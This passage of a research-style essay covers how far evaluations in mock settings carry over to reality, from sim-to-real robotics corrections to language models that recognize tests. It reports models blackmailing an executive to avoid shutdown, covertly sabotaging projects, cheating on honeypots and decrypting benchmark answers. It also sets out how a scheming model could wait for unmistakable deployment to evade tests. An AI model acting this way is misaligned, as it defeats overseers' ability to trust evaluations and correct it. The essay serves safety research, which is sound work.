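Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 percent of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 separate paired runs, it succeeds 46 times in simulation (92 percent) and 40 times in reality (80 percent). Seven pairs succeed only in simulation and one succeeds only in reality. The average difference between reality and simulation is (1 − 7)/50, or −12 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the real success rate is 90 − 12 = 78 percent.

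The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the pairs. Each pair has a difference of −1, 0 or +1, and the variance of those differences is

8/50 − 0.12² = 0.146.

Dividing by 50 gives 0.0029 for the average difference. The simulated runs add 0.9 × 0.1/1,000, or 0.0001. The square root of the total is about 0.055, and 1.96 times that is about 11 points, so the 95 percent range is about 67 to 89 percent. This calculation uses a normal approximation, whereas Badithela and colleagues use stricter intervals that remain valid for small samples.

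The correction removed a serious error, since the simulator's 90 percent lies outside the corrected range. But the 50 real runs alone would have given an estimate of 80 percent and a range of about 69 to 91 percent, which is almost as narrow. The 1,000 simulated runs added about as much precision as three more real runs would have. A million simulated runs would hardly do better, because they can't reduce the uncertainty about the difference between simulation and reality.

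Simulation adds more precision when it predicts which particular runs will fail. In general, it helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. In the example, the variance is 0.146 for the differences and 0.160 for the real scores, so the benefit is small.

Badithela and colleagues found the same dependence in experiments with a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. In two cases, where the correlations between real and simulated scores were 0.72 and 0.59, the method needed 20 to 25 percent fewer real trials to reach the same precision. In a third case, the correlation was about zero and the method saved no trials. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulation with intervals that stay valid whenever the tester decides to stop. That would suit evaluators who watch results as they arrive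 and may be tempted to stop when the results look favorable.

All of this assumes that the paired tasks are a random sample of the tasks the claim covers. If the tester pairs only easy tasks, the correction will be wrong for hard ones. Hickok's results show that it may also be wrong for a different policy, so each new policy needs its own pairs.

### Lights that were still on

Even after correcting an average, researchers do not know which simulated passes to trust. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this question in a smart home, where an AI agent might switch lights and appliances. They ran matching commands in a simulator called SimuHome and on real smart lights, which they monitored with a camera. They used the camera readings as evidence only in sessions where they had first confirmed that the camera could distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one.

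SimuHome passed all 240 trials in the main test with lights. In 42 of them, the camera showed that the real light had not yet changed at the time of the check, a fraction of a second after the command. All 42 involved switching a light off. The smart-home software reported the light's state incorrectly in 20 of the 240 trials. Once the lights had settled, every trial passed.

The same 240 runs had a failure rate of 18 percent, 8 percent or zero, depending on what Zhan and colleagues checked and when. They used lamps because a brief delay in a lamp is harmless, but they point out that a heater on a smart plug also has only a reported state. Some reports stay wrong for much longer. When somebody switched on a television without using the smart-home system, the system kept reporting it as off for at least about 160 seconds.

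Zhan and colleagues also tested whether a second simulator would reveal the first one's errors. They tried 160 cases with known real outcomes in S5-HES, another smart-home simulator. It could not evaluate the 40 cases with the shortest delay because its clock moves in steps of a tenth of a second. Its results matched SimuHome's in all of the other 120, including 21 in which the camera had recorded a failure. Requiring both simulators to pass a trial reduced the share of false passes from 18.75 to 17.5 percent, but only because S5-HES had not evaluated some of the cases.

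Two simulators therefore don't provide independent evidence if their designers left out the same things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that a learned simulator can fail in the same way as the policy it is testing if the two share training data. AI audits could face this problem when related models play the agent, the simulated world and the judge.

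Measurements could partly predict the smart-home failures. Zhan and colleagues estimated the risk of failure for different kinds of checks, then applied the estimates to a new setup in which a door sensor switched on a lamp. In all 11 sessions, the estimates were more accurate than a baseline that didn't account for what each check was meant to detect. But a simple table of delays measured for each device did better in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting.

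These predictions come from one home. In a second home and an office with different equipment, neither the reported states nor the settled lights produced a false pass in 200 trials, although the cameras there could not time failures shorter than a second. How reliable a simulated pass is therefore depends on the installation, and evaluators have to measure it again when the installation changes.

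### What carries over to dangerous AI

Evaluators of dangerous AI often can't run even the few real trials that roboticists can. Without the 50 pairs in the worked example, the tester would have only the simulator's 90 percent and couldn't know it was too high. Evaluators can get pairs for some tasks. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5 on both mock hacking exercises and a live university network, and developers can check forecasts of milder misbehavior against what a released model does. But a correction measured on tasks with blocked permissions may not apply to tasks that involve stealing weights.

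Sometimes researchers can build a harmless version of the real case, like the inert bomb used to test an airport checkpoint. The Gemini Robotics Team used their video model to look for unsafe behavior in scenes too risky to stage, such as those with sharp objects. They then recreated some of the scenes with real props, and the robot behaved unsafely there too. Such examples show that a simulator can find real hazards, but measuring how often its predictions are right would also require counting the ones that did not come true.

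The other difference is that an ordinary robot policy does not reason about whether it is in a simulator. Kadian's navigation models exploited the simulator's wall-sliding because training had rewarded it, and they would have tried the same moves anywhere. A language model that recognizes a test may behave differently outside it. Hickok's language-model agent could in principle have recognized the simulator, but it had no obvious reason to place a toy boat differently there. A correlation measured on models that don't recognize tests may therefore not hold for a newer model that does.

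Paired trials would still work with such a model, because they measure the whole difference between the two settings, whatever causes it. Randomization is less reliable. If a model misbehaves across hundreds of varied scenarios, the result probably doesn't depend on one odd file name. But if it behaves well in all of them, it may be responding to something they share, such as the lack of a real user.

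American nuclear weapons laboratories have worked without full tests for much longer. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, but the laboratories still have to judge each year whether the weapons would work. Using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, they divide the weapon's operation into stages and work out what each stage needs to succeed. For example, the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon has to release enough energy to ignite the second. The margin M is the difference between the expected value and the minimum required, and the uncertainty U covers possible errors in measurements, computer models and manufacturing. The laboratories want M/U to be comfortably above 1 at every stage. They base the numbers on tests of parts, experiments with plutonium that stop short of a chain reaction, and records of more than 1,000 earlier nuclear tests.

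Evaluators could argue about capability in the same way. Suppose a developer decides that a model is safe to release if it would succeed in fewer than 50 percent of attempts to break into a certain kind of network. The model succeeds in 20 percent of attempts on a mock network, so the margin M is 30 points. Better prompts and tools might add 10 points to the success rate, as they nearly did for AISI. Easier routes into the real network might add another 10, and chance in the test results might add 5. Then U is 25 points and M/U is 1.2, which is too close to 1 because a modest mistake in any of the estimates could use up the margin. A model that succeeded in only 2 percent of attempts would have a ratio of 1.9.

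The laboratories can check their computer models against past nuclear tests, but evaluators have no comparable record of AI systems stealing their own weights. An AI system, unlike a warhead, may also recognize that it is being tested. For a claim about propensity, the uncertainty U would have to cover the possibility that the system acts differently when the consequences are real, and tests in mock environments alone can't show how large that difference might be.

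## How models behave when they recognize a test

The assumption that a model behaves the same in mock and real settings is false for any model that changes its behavior when it recognizes a test. Researchers have run experiments to find out which models do this and whether they then behave better or worse.

Evaluation awareness changes a test result only if several steps occur, any of which may not. For example, a coding agent that finds a password it has no permission to use may notice that the company's files are oddly tidy and conclude that it is being tested. It may write this down or keep silent. It may then guess, rightly or wrongly, what the test measures, such as obedience or persistence. It may act on that guess or do what it would have done anyway.

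A little algebra shows how much these steps matter. Suppose a model thinks it is in a test in a share m of mock runs and a share r of real ones. It does harm at rate t when it thinks so, and at rate b when it believes that the setting is real. If nothing else differs between the settings, then

real harm rate − mock harm rate = (m − r)(b − t).

A result from a mock environment holds in the real setting if the model suspects a test equally often in both, or if suspicion doesn't change its behavior. Most measurements of evaluation awareness estimate only how often the model suspects a test in the mock environment.

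### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

The most direct way to learn whether a model recognizes tests is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation (413 did) or from real use (333 did). They ended each transcript with a closed question, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally, and averaged each model's verdicts over up to five such questions. They calculated the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three companies did better than its predecessors.

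These figures show what a model can recognize when asked, which may be more than it considers during a task, because the question itself may raise the suspicion. Using a fixed set of questions lowered some models' scores by up to 0.08, so the wording also matters. The choice of transcripts can distort the result too. In a side experiment, all six models rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in the verdicts. A model that seems to recognize tests may partly be recognizing another model's style.

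Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so evaluators can also search it for remarks such as "this could be a test". This avoids prompting the model but misses whatever it doesn't write. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI's tests of two successive Claude models, in which the two measures moved in opposite directions. When AISI asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. But the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. Evaluators who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen, even though the newer model was better at recognizing tests.

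The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the safety testing of another model, warns that silence is not itself evidence that a model is unaware of being tested. This is almost exactly right for Opus 4.6. If it mentioned a test only in runs where it would also have identified one when asked, then it would have identified one in (45.5 − 2.3)/97.7, or 44.2 percent, of silent runs, barely below the 45.5 percent for all runs.

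Beam's developers compare how often such remarks occur in safety evaluations and in deployment traffic. This comparison estimates m − r, at least for suspicions that the model voices. The developers expect more remarks in evaluations where a user tries to trick the model into breaking its rules, and they think that recognizing the trick may help the model resist it.

Training can change how often a model writes that it is being tested without necessarily changing how often it recognizes a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied a part of OpenAI's o3 training that aimed only to improve capabilities. The share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although this training included no alignment tests. They also tracked metagaming, their broader term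 for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the story of the scenario. In one scenario, which tempts an agent to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 percent of runs late in this training to 2.7 percent in the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the released model behaved well for better reasons or still reasoned about grading and oversight without writing it down.

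They also found that the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever was grading it. They had to read many transcripts by hand to notice this, because a search for "test" or "evaluation" would have missed these remarks.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers can also look for recognition in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They typically train a probe, a simple formula that predicts from the activations whether the text comes from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite one study that found such a signal in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and another that found it across four families of open models. A probe can detect recognition that the model never mentions in its output. But activations may contain information that doesn't affect the model's choices, so a successful probe doesn't show that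 recognizing a test changes the model's behavior.

Anthropic's automated audits also try to connect evaluation awareness to the model's behavior. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each transcript, and a judge model rates evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the readings link the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored that high, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

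That is a high figure, but cheema objects that Anthropic's system card, the report it published with the model, gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behavior. The objection is strong, because the 43 percent is compatible with nearly any conclusion. Suppose that 1 percent of the transcripts contained serious misbehavior. If awareness caused all of it, the rate without awareness would be zero. If awareness instead prevented misbehavior in every transcript where it shaped a choice, the rate without it would be 44 percent. The choices the judge counted might also have nothing to do with harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes, but even an exact count would not narrow this range.

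### Blackmail in scenarios the model called real

To estimate the effect, researchers have to compare what a model does when it thinks it is being tested with what it does when it thinks the setting is real. Anthropic's 2025 blackmail study made an early comparison. Claude Opus 4 handled email for a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. In one version, the prompt told the model to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was being tested.

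If belief alone caused this difference, b − t would be 48.6 points. A model that suspected a test in 60 percent of mock runs but only 10 percent of real ones would then commit blackmail about 24 points more often in the real setting. But the study didn't assign the beliefs. The model in effect sorted its own runs by saying what it believed, much as Milgram's subjects sorted themselves by reporting whether they had thought the shocks were real. Close attention to the threat of shutdown, for example, might have made the model more likely both to commit blackmail and to say the scenario was real. And because the prompt raised the possibility of a test, the study can't show how often the model would have thought of it unprompted.

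This was also the reverse of Milgram's result, where subjects who firmly believed the shocks were real mostly gave weaker ones. A difference in incentives may explain this. Milgram's subjects had nothing to gain from hurting someone they believed was really being shocked. In the blackmail scenario, if the situation is real, so is the shutdown, and blackmail might prevent it.

The 2026 follow-up by Lynch and colleagues found no comparable gap in its sabotage scenario. In 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It covertly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs (58 percent) and in 4 of the other 8 (50 percent), but with so few runs the true difference could be tens of percentage points in either direction. Lynch and colleagues find it striking that the model with nearly all of the covert sabotage also suspected a test most often. The non-Gemini models wrote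 of such a suspicion in at most 2 of 20 runs. Gemini may have treated the whole scenario as a test even in the runs where it didn't mention one, in which case comparing its runs with one another would miss the effect.

### Editing the reasoning or the activations

Researchers can avoid the self-sorting problem by changing the model's apparent belief themselves. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an experiment that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran with OpenAI. Covert misbehavior became more common when the researchers deleted remarks recognizing the test from the model's reasoning, and less common when they inserted such remarks, taken from other transcripts, into reasoning that had none. Researchers can edit transcripts of real incidents in a similar way.

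This is better evidence that awareness affects conduct than the blackmail comparison is, because the researchers chose which runs would contain the remark. But if the inserted remark also includes a claim that a grader may reward honesty, the experiment also tests the effect of that belief. Deleting a remark has a different weakness, since the model may still recognize the test from everything else it has read. Hobbhahn offers this as one possible reason why the edits did not eliminate the misbehavior or produce it every time.

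Steering changes a model's activations instead of editing text. Researchers find a direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept, then add or subtract it while the model runs. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal features that had become much more active during alignment training. Many were associated with things being fake, including one for fake or suspicious content. According to Hobbhahn's description of the result in the model's system card, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more when some of these features were suppressed.

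This suggests that the unaltered model behaved as well as it did partly because it recognized the tests. Hobbhahn calls the result "very consistent" with that explanation but thinks that questions about causation remain. One is whether the suppressed feature also helps the model notice suspicious content in general. If it does, a model without it might fall for a fraudulent email or miss signs that an instruction is harmful, so its conduct would get worse even if it had never suspected a test. Researchers could separate these explanations by checking whether suppressing the feature also makes the model more gullible in tasks where it doesn't matter whether the model suspects a test.

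Researchers have also checked steering on a model whose reaction to tests they already knew. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes how one team trained a model to add type hints, which are labels for the kinds of data a program uses, to code it wrote in evaluations but not in deployment. The hints show that the model has recognized a test even if its reasoning doesn't mention one. Steering the model toward deployment reduced the hints, so the method can change a behavior that depends on recognition. However, a habit trained deliberately may be easier to switch off than one that arose by accident.

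When Abdelnabi and Salem steered several other reasoning models toward or away from test awareness in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, the effect on safety-related behavior varied in both size and direction. They point out that a model may become more willing to carry out a harmful request if it thinks nothing real will follow. Researchers therefore have to measure the sign of b − t for each model and each kind of behavior. Because steering alters the model, the experiment can show that the behavior depends on recognition, but not how often the unaltered model that users will get would misbehave in deployment.

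### What the model thinks the test measures

The direction may vary partly because a model that recognizes a test still has to work out what the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model, as it responded to a set of prompts called FORTRESS. When the model took a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it took the request as a test of its boundaries. Counting both cases simply as evaluation awareness would average two different reactions together.

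Models also guess wrong about what a test rewards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how a model could correctly recognize an alignment test but conclude that it rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. In several of their scenarios, the model often reasoned about graders and still misbehaved at a high rate.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested the effect of such guesses at OpenAI. They used long tasks in which an agent runs into an obstacle, such as a warning or restriction, and has to decide how to respond. All six models they studied had lower success rates in the evaluations than in comparable situations in production, where people use the models for actual work. The evaluations therefore made the agents look less safe than they were in use, which is the opposite of what would happen if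 the models simply behaved better when they suspected a test.

Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents about the evaluation. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective shifted success rates substantially, while telling it an incorrect one shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. The models with the largest gaps between evaluation and production also wrote down a wrong objective most often. An agent that thinks it is being graded on persistence, for example, has a reason to get around a restriction that it would respect during ordinary work.

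The experiment shows that an agent's idea of the objective can change what it does, but not that wrong ideas caused the whole gap. Evaluators tend to build difficult dilemmas, and if those dilemmas were harder than the ones that arise in production, the agents would do worse in the evaluations whatever they believed. Hsu and Arnesen therefore say only that awareness of the objective may explain the gap.

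A small chess experiment also distinguishes knowing about a test from knowing what it measures. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess, and gave it access to a chess engine. Astra used the engine in all 20 games without saying so in its final output. Hoang then added a file that defined "your own ability" as what the model can work out through its own reasoning, and Astra used the engine in none of 5 games. Both versions of the prompt mentioned an evaluation, so knowing about the test was not enough to stop Astra from using the engine. However, besides clarifying the objective, the new file came close to forbidding the engine. Five games is also a very small sample. A model that still used the engine 30 percent of the time would go five games without using it about one time in six.

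Recognizing a test can also distort the results when the test measures capability. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a test and decrypted the answers.

### One added line and Claude Fable 5.2

The clearest sign that a recent model changes its behavior for a test comes from an experiment that took a couple of days. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task that offers a tempting way to cheat. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the start of the prompt cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53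 percent.

The only planned difference between the runs was one line, which is good evidence that the line caused Fable 5.2's drop. It is less clear why. Hsu and Arnesen found that a bare statement about being evaluated changed little, but peralice's line also gives a clue to the objective by mentioning the agent's behavior. Fable 5.2 may have reacted to that clue rather than to the news that it was being tested. A version that described a benchmark of programming speed would help separate these explanations, since it would announce a test without suggesting a check for misconduct.

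The 34 percent is not an estimate of how often Fable 5.2 cheats in deployment either, because the model may have suspected a test in many runs even without the line. Suppose it suspected a test in half of the runs without the line and in all of the runs with it, and that it cheats 7 percent of the time whenever it suspects a test. It would then have to cheat in 61 percent of the runs where it didn't suspect a test to average 34 percent. That would be slightly worse than Fable 5.1's rate without the line, but an evaluator who compared only the two averages would see a large improvement.

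Other results in the same post give this possibility some support. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs across a set of honeypots, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it did exploit grading flaws that nobody had planted in a task from an ordinary programming benchmark. peralice tentatively thinks that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and differs mainly in how well it tells honeypots apart from other tasks. This view rests on very little data. peralice chose the extra line because it had seemed the most telling change in earlier work, and tried it in only one environment. peralice also later withdrew the post's original title, which called the model paranoid.

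The experiment also provides a small part of what cheema found missing from the system card. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In this one environment, telling the model about the test reduced misconduct by 27 points. Anthropic could measure the effect across its own audits by rerunning a random sample of the scenarios with and without a line telling the model about the test, then reporting the difference. The difference would be smaller in audits that already look like tests, so Anthropic would also need to report how often the model suspected a test without the line.

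### Whether the real setting would also look like a test

These experiments mostly estimate the second factor in the formula, b − t. The first factor also depends on r, how often the model would suspect a test in the real setting. In ordinary use, models seldom say they suspect one. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 percent of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT replies. By comparison, the o3 training model remarked on being tested in 20.6 percent of alignment tests. OpenAI notes in its work on replayed conversations that tests drawn from production traffic can avoid much of this difference.

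For a claim about a high-stakes setting, the right comparison is a real high-stakes task, not ordinary use. Few users give an agent a chance to steal its own weights, so a model could reasonably suspect a test whenever such a chance appears. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that if the task itself raises the suspicion, the same task will also raise it in deployment, so the evaluation still represents deployment reasonably well. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* supports the premise that the task itself raises suspicion. In its experiments on open models, awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario looked.

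Suppose a model knows that 999 of every 1,000 opportunities to steal weights are staged. Suppose also that certain clues appear in 80 percent of staged cases and 20 percent of real ones. The model then meets a real opportunity with none of the clues. Their absence is four times as likely in a real case as in a staged one, which lowers the odds of a test from 999 to 1 to about 250 to 1. A model that reasoned this way would still be almost certain that the real opportunity was a test. Then m and r would both be close to 1, and the mock result would transfer as far as this premise is concerned.

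That would be reassuring only if the model had behaved well in the mock environment. A model that does harm there because it thinks nothing is at stake would do the same harm in a real setting that it mistook for a test. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which cheema quotes, tries to prevent this by asking the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and to act as if the consequences may be real. If a model did so, b and t would be equal, and its ability to recognize tests would no longer affect the result. The drop from 34 to 7 percent suggests that Fable 5.2 does not yet behave that way.

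## Whether a safe test can ever pass for a dangerous setting

A model that can't tell a real opportunity from a staged one has no basis for treating them differently. But a model with a harmful goal could behave well whenever it was in doubt and wait until it was sure an opportunity was real. Researchers call such a model a schemer because it does what its developers want in order to be released. In a 2026 LessWrong post, Charlie Griffin and co-authors argued that better mock environments can't fully solve this problem, because a test has to be safe, while a useful deployment necessarily involves danger. They call this difference the safe-to-dangerous shift.

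The argument doesn't require the model to have feelings or conscious plans. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, compare it to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. Those tests were misleading even though the cars had no intentions.

### The steps of the argument

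1. A test of an untrusted model has to limit the harm the model can do.
2. A useful deployment has to give the model some power to affect the world, and so some power to do harm.
3. The test and the deployment therefore always differ.
4. A capable enough model can detect the difference in at least some cases.
5. A schemer needs only some cases in which it is sure that the setting is real.

If all five hold, good behavior in a mock environment doesn't rule out serious harm after release.

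Tests need limits partly because, as Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation*, a model under test can harm organizations that do not train, evaluate or host it. Lu adds that evaluators sometimes relax safeguards on purpose to see what a model does without them. The limits can be looser when the possible harm is small. A company could let a coding agent work on real files to test whether it skips a required review, since somebody can undo the damage. The argument for limits is strongest for harms that nobody can undo, such as an escape.

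The second step depends on the word "useful". Kovařík and colleagues mention that a developer could restrict the situations a deployed model encounters to ones that match the tests. A model that answers algebra questions would lose little of its usefulness, but an agent that runs a company's servers would lose most of it.

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. Safe and dangerous settings differ in what would happen if the model did harm, and the model can't observe that in advance. A mock server that discards a stolen file can look exactly like a real one until the model steals the file, and by then the test has recorded the theft. So the argument also depends on the claim that limiting harm leaves traces a model can find before it acts. That claim is probably true of most current mock environments, but it doesn't follow from the first three steps.

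### How much a clean record proves

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is disposed to misbehave in earnest. Such a model passes a test only if it spots that it is a test, which it does with probability s. A well-disposed model always passes. After a clean result, the chance that the model is badly disposed is

0.1s / (0.1s + 0.9).

A clean result lowers a 10 percent prior probability that the model is badly disposed to about 9 percent (0.09/0.99) if such a model would spot the test 90 percent of the time, and to about 1 percent (0.01/0.91) if it would spot the test 10 percent of the time. The transcripts could be identical in the two cases, so evaluators need another way to estimate s, the probability that a badly disposed model would spot the test.

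Running more tests helps if the model's chances of spotting them are independent. A badly disposed model that spots each test 90 percent of the time would spot all 20 in a set only 12 percent of the time, so 20 clean results would lower a 10 percent probability that the model is badly disposed to 1.3 percent. But one laboratory's tests often share software and authors, so a model that recognizes one may recognize them all. In that case, 20 clean results provide little more evidence than one.

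Kovařík and colleagues work through a larger example, in which a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if none shows sabotage, releases it and uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the assistant is misaligned. If a misaligned assistant would sabotage 1 percent of all tasks at random, passing every test lowers that chance to less than 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant would always know when it is being tested and care only about deployment, the chance stays at 50 percent.

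### Recognizing deployment

These calculations leave out a better strategy for a schemer. *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* (Kovařík et al., 2026) describes a model that behaves well by default and misbehaves only when it is confident that it has been deployed. This model passes every test, even if it never recognizes that it is being tested. In the formula above, its chance of passing is 1 rather than s, so a clean record leaves the 10 percent unchanged.

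The 2025 paper gives an everyday example of the same pattern, in which HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began rejecting them after a later software update. Unlike Volkswagen's software, the printers did not need to recognize a test, because the change came after testing was over.

Deployments that a model can recognize as real can matter even if they are rare. If a model can be sure of its situation in 1 percent of real high-stakes tasks, the chance that it encounters at least one such case in n tasks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 percent for 100 tasks and over 99 percent for 500.

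Average measures of realism can miss this problem. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, derives a limit on how far a model's conduct can differ between test and deployment:

difference in expected harm ≤ B√(2I).

Here B is the greatest harm a single act can do, and I is the mutual information between the setting and what the model observes, which measures how much the observations reveal about the setting on average. If tests and deployments are equally common, I ranges from 0, if they look identical to the model, to about 0.69, if the model can always tell them apart. The limit assumes that the same act counts as equally harmful in both settings.

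Suppose that 1 percent of deployments are unmistakable and the rest look the same as tests. A schemer that acts only in the unmistakable cases would pass every test and do harm in 1 percent of deployments. Yet the environment would seem almost perfectly realistic, because I would be about 0.0035, or half a percent of its maximum. The 1-point difference in harm is well within the formula's limit, which allows a difference of about 8 percentage points when B is 1.

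The waiting strategy requires the model to expect both testing and deployment, and to judge correctly which situations nobody could have staged. An overconfident schemer would fall for a convincing test. The model also has to expect enough unmistakably real situations to make waiting worthwhile. Kovařík and colleagues show in the 2025 paper that if such situations are rare, a schemer may do better to act when it has no evidence of whether it is being tested. Tests can then catch it, and more tests can help. If such situations are common, the schemer can wait for them, and more tests make no difference. UK AISI acknowledges that its own sabotage tests might miss a sophisticated model that acts only when confident of success.

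A commenter on the 2026 post worries that measuring ever more kinds of awareness will create false confidence, since a model might care less about whether it is deployed than about whether it could get away with a particular act. The post largely accepts this, and says a strategic model should base its decision on whether an action could backfire and how much the model would gain. On this view, close monitoring after release makes a real opportunity more like a test, even if the model knows it is real.

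### Comparing two fakes

Evaluators can't watch a new model in deployment before they deploy it. They could instead build two mock environments, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and compare the model's behavior in the two. But both environments have to be safe, so a scheming model could correctly identify both as tests, behave well in both, and still do harm after release.

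Measures of whether a model recognizes a test have the same weakness. Asking the model whether it is being tested works only if it answers honestly and tries its best. Evaluators can instead read its activations or written reasoning. But to check those methods, they need cases in which the model really is deployed, and a new model has none. EvalDetectBench included conversations from real use, but the models it tested only judged finished transcripts, while a deployed agent can investigate its surroundings.

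Griffin and co-authors don't find this difficulty surprising, because a reliable measure of realism would solve a large part of the alignment problem. Developers could use it to build training environments that a model couldn't tell from reality, and then train out any bad behavior they could identify there.

Evaluators can still learn something from testing whether a model can tell two fake settings apart, if that is easier than telling a real test from a real deployment. A model that fails the easier task would probably fail the harder one too, as in the "even easier" argument about capabilities, but here too the model may fail on purpose. Evaluators also have to know how hard the real distinction is, and one overlooked clue could make it trivial.

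Evaluators also need to look at more than average accuracy. Suppose a model can identify the setting with certainty in 2 percent of cases and guesses in the rest. It will be right 51 percent of the time, and evaluators would need about 10,000 trials to distinguish that reliably from pure guessing. Asking for the model's confidence and checking its most confident answers would reveal such cases much sooner, provided it reports its confidence honestly.

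### Limits on what models can tell

Current models are far from perfect at recognizing tests, as their EvalDetectBench scores showed. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling tests from deployment in one setting, and about the same otherwise. AISI expects more capable models to recognize its tests more easily, so these results can support an argument about the models tested but not about their successors.

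In a follow-up post, *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, Griffin and co-authors propose getting a firmer limit by having a team of trusted human experts do the investigating. The experts work in two settings without being told which is which. One is modeled on the evaluation. The other gives them the real access that a deployed model would have, which is acceptable because the developer already trusts them. If the experts can't tell the settings apart, that is some evidence that a model of roughly expert ability couldn't either.

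Models may be better than people at one part of this task, inferring where a text came from, so the proposal adds a second stage in which the developer uses the correct answers to train the untrusted model to classify the experts' transcripts. Griffin and co-authors think that an expert-level model is unlikely to be able to resist this training, and the model takes no actions during it. The main gap they see is that the experts choose where to look, and the model judges only what the experts found. A model that chose where to look itself might find more.

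The experts' work would be expensive, so the post suggests starting with cheaper checks, such as training a classifier on the opening prompts alone or on transcripts from a weaker model already in use. The post says none of this is likely to work for systems far beyond human ability.

Rare cases are a problem here too. If the experts complete 300 tasks with real access and are never justifiably certain that the setting is real, the true share of unmistakably real tasks could still be as high as 1 percent. A commenter on the post objects that a model might have a billion interactions after release and need to be sure only once. This exaggerates the numbers, since most of those interactions would offer no chance of serious harm, but a limit of 1 percent isn't very reassuring even with a few hundred serious opportunities.

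Developers could also try to make models less able to tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists one option, which is to limit what models learn about evaluations during training. Santos-Grueiro tried a more direct method on two small open models, penalizing them during training when a second network could identify the setting from their internal activity. This reduced bad behavior that depended on the setting, with no measurable loss of usefulness. But in some cases the behavior disappeared while the setting could still be identified, and in others the behavior returned as the penalty increased. The settings were also simple labels, such as the kind of person asking the question, that the models had been trained to respond to in the experiment, and what a model has learned on its own about how tests look may be harder to remove.

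### Whether doubt restrains a model

Uncertainty can limit the harm a schemer does even if tests don't expose it. Suppose that the company with the coding assistant makes its tests indistinguishable from deployment. A misaligned assistant then has to use the same sabotage rate p in both. If it gains 1 from each sabotaged task after release and nothing from anything else, its expected gain over 1,000 tests and 10,000 uses is

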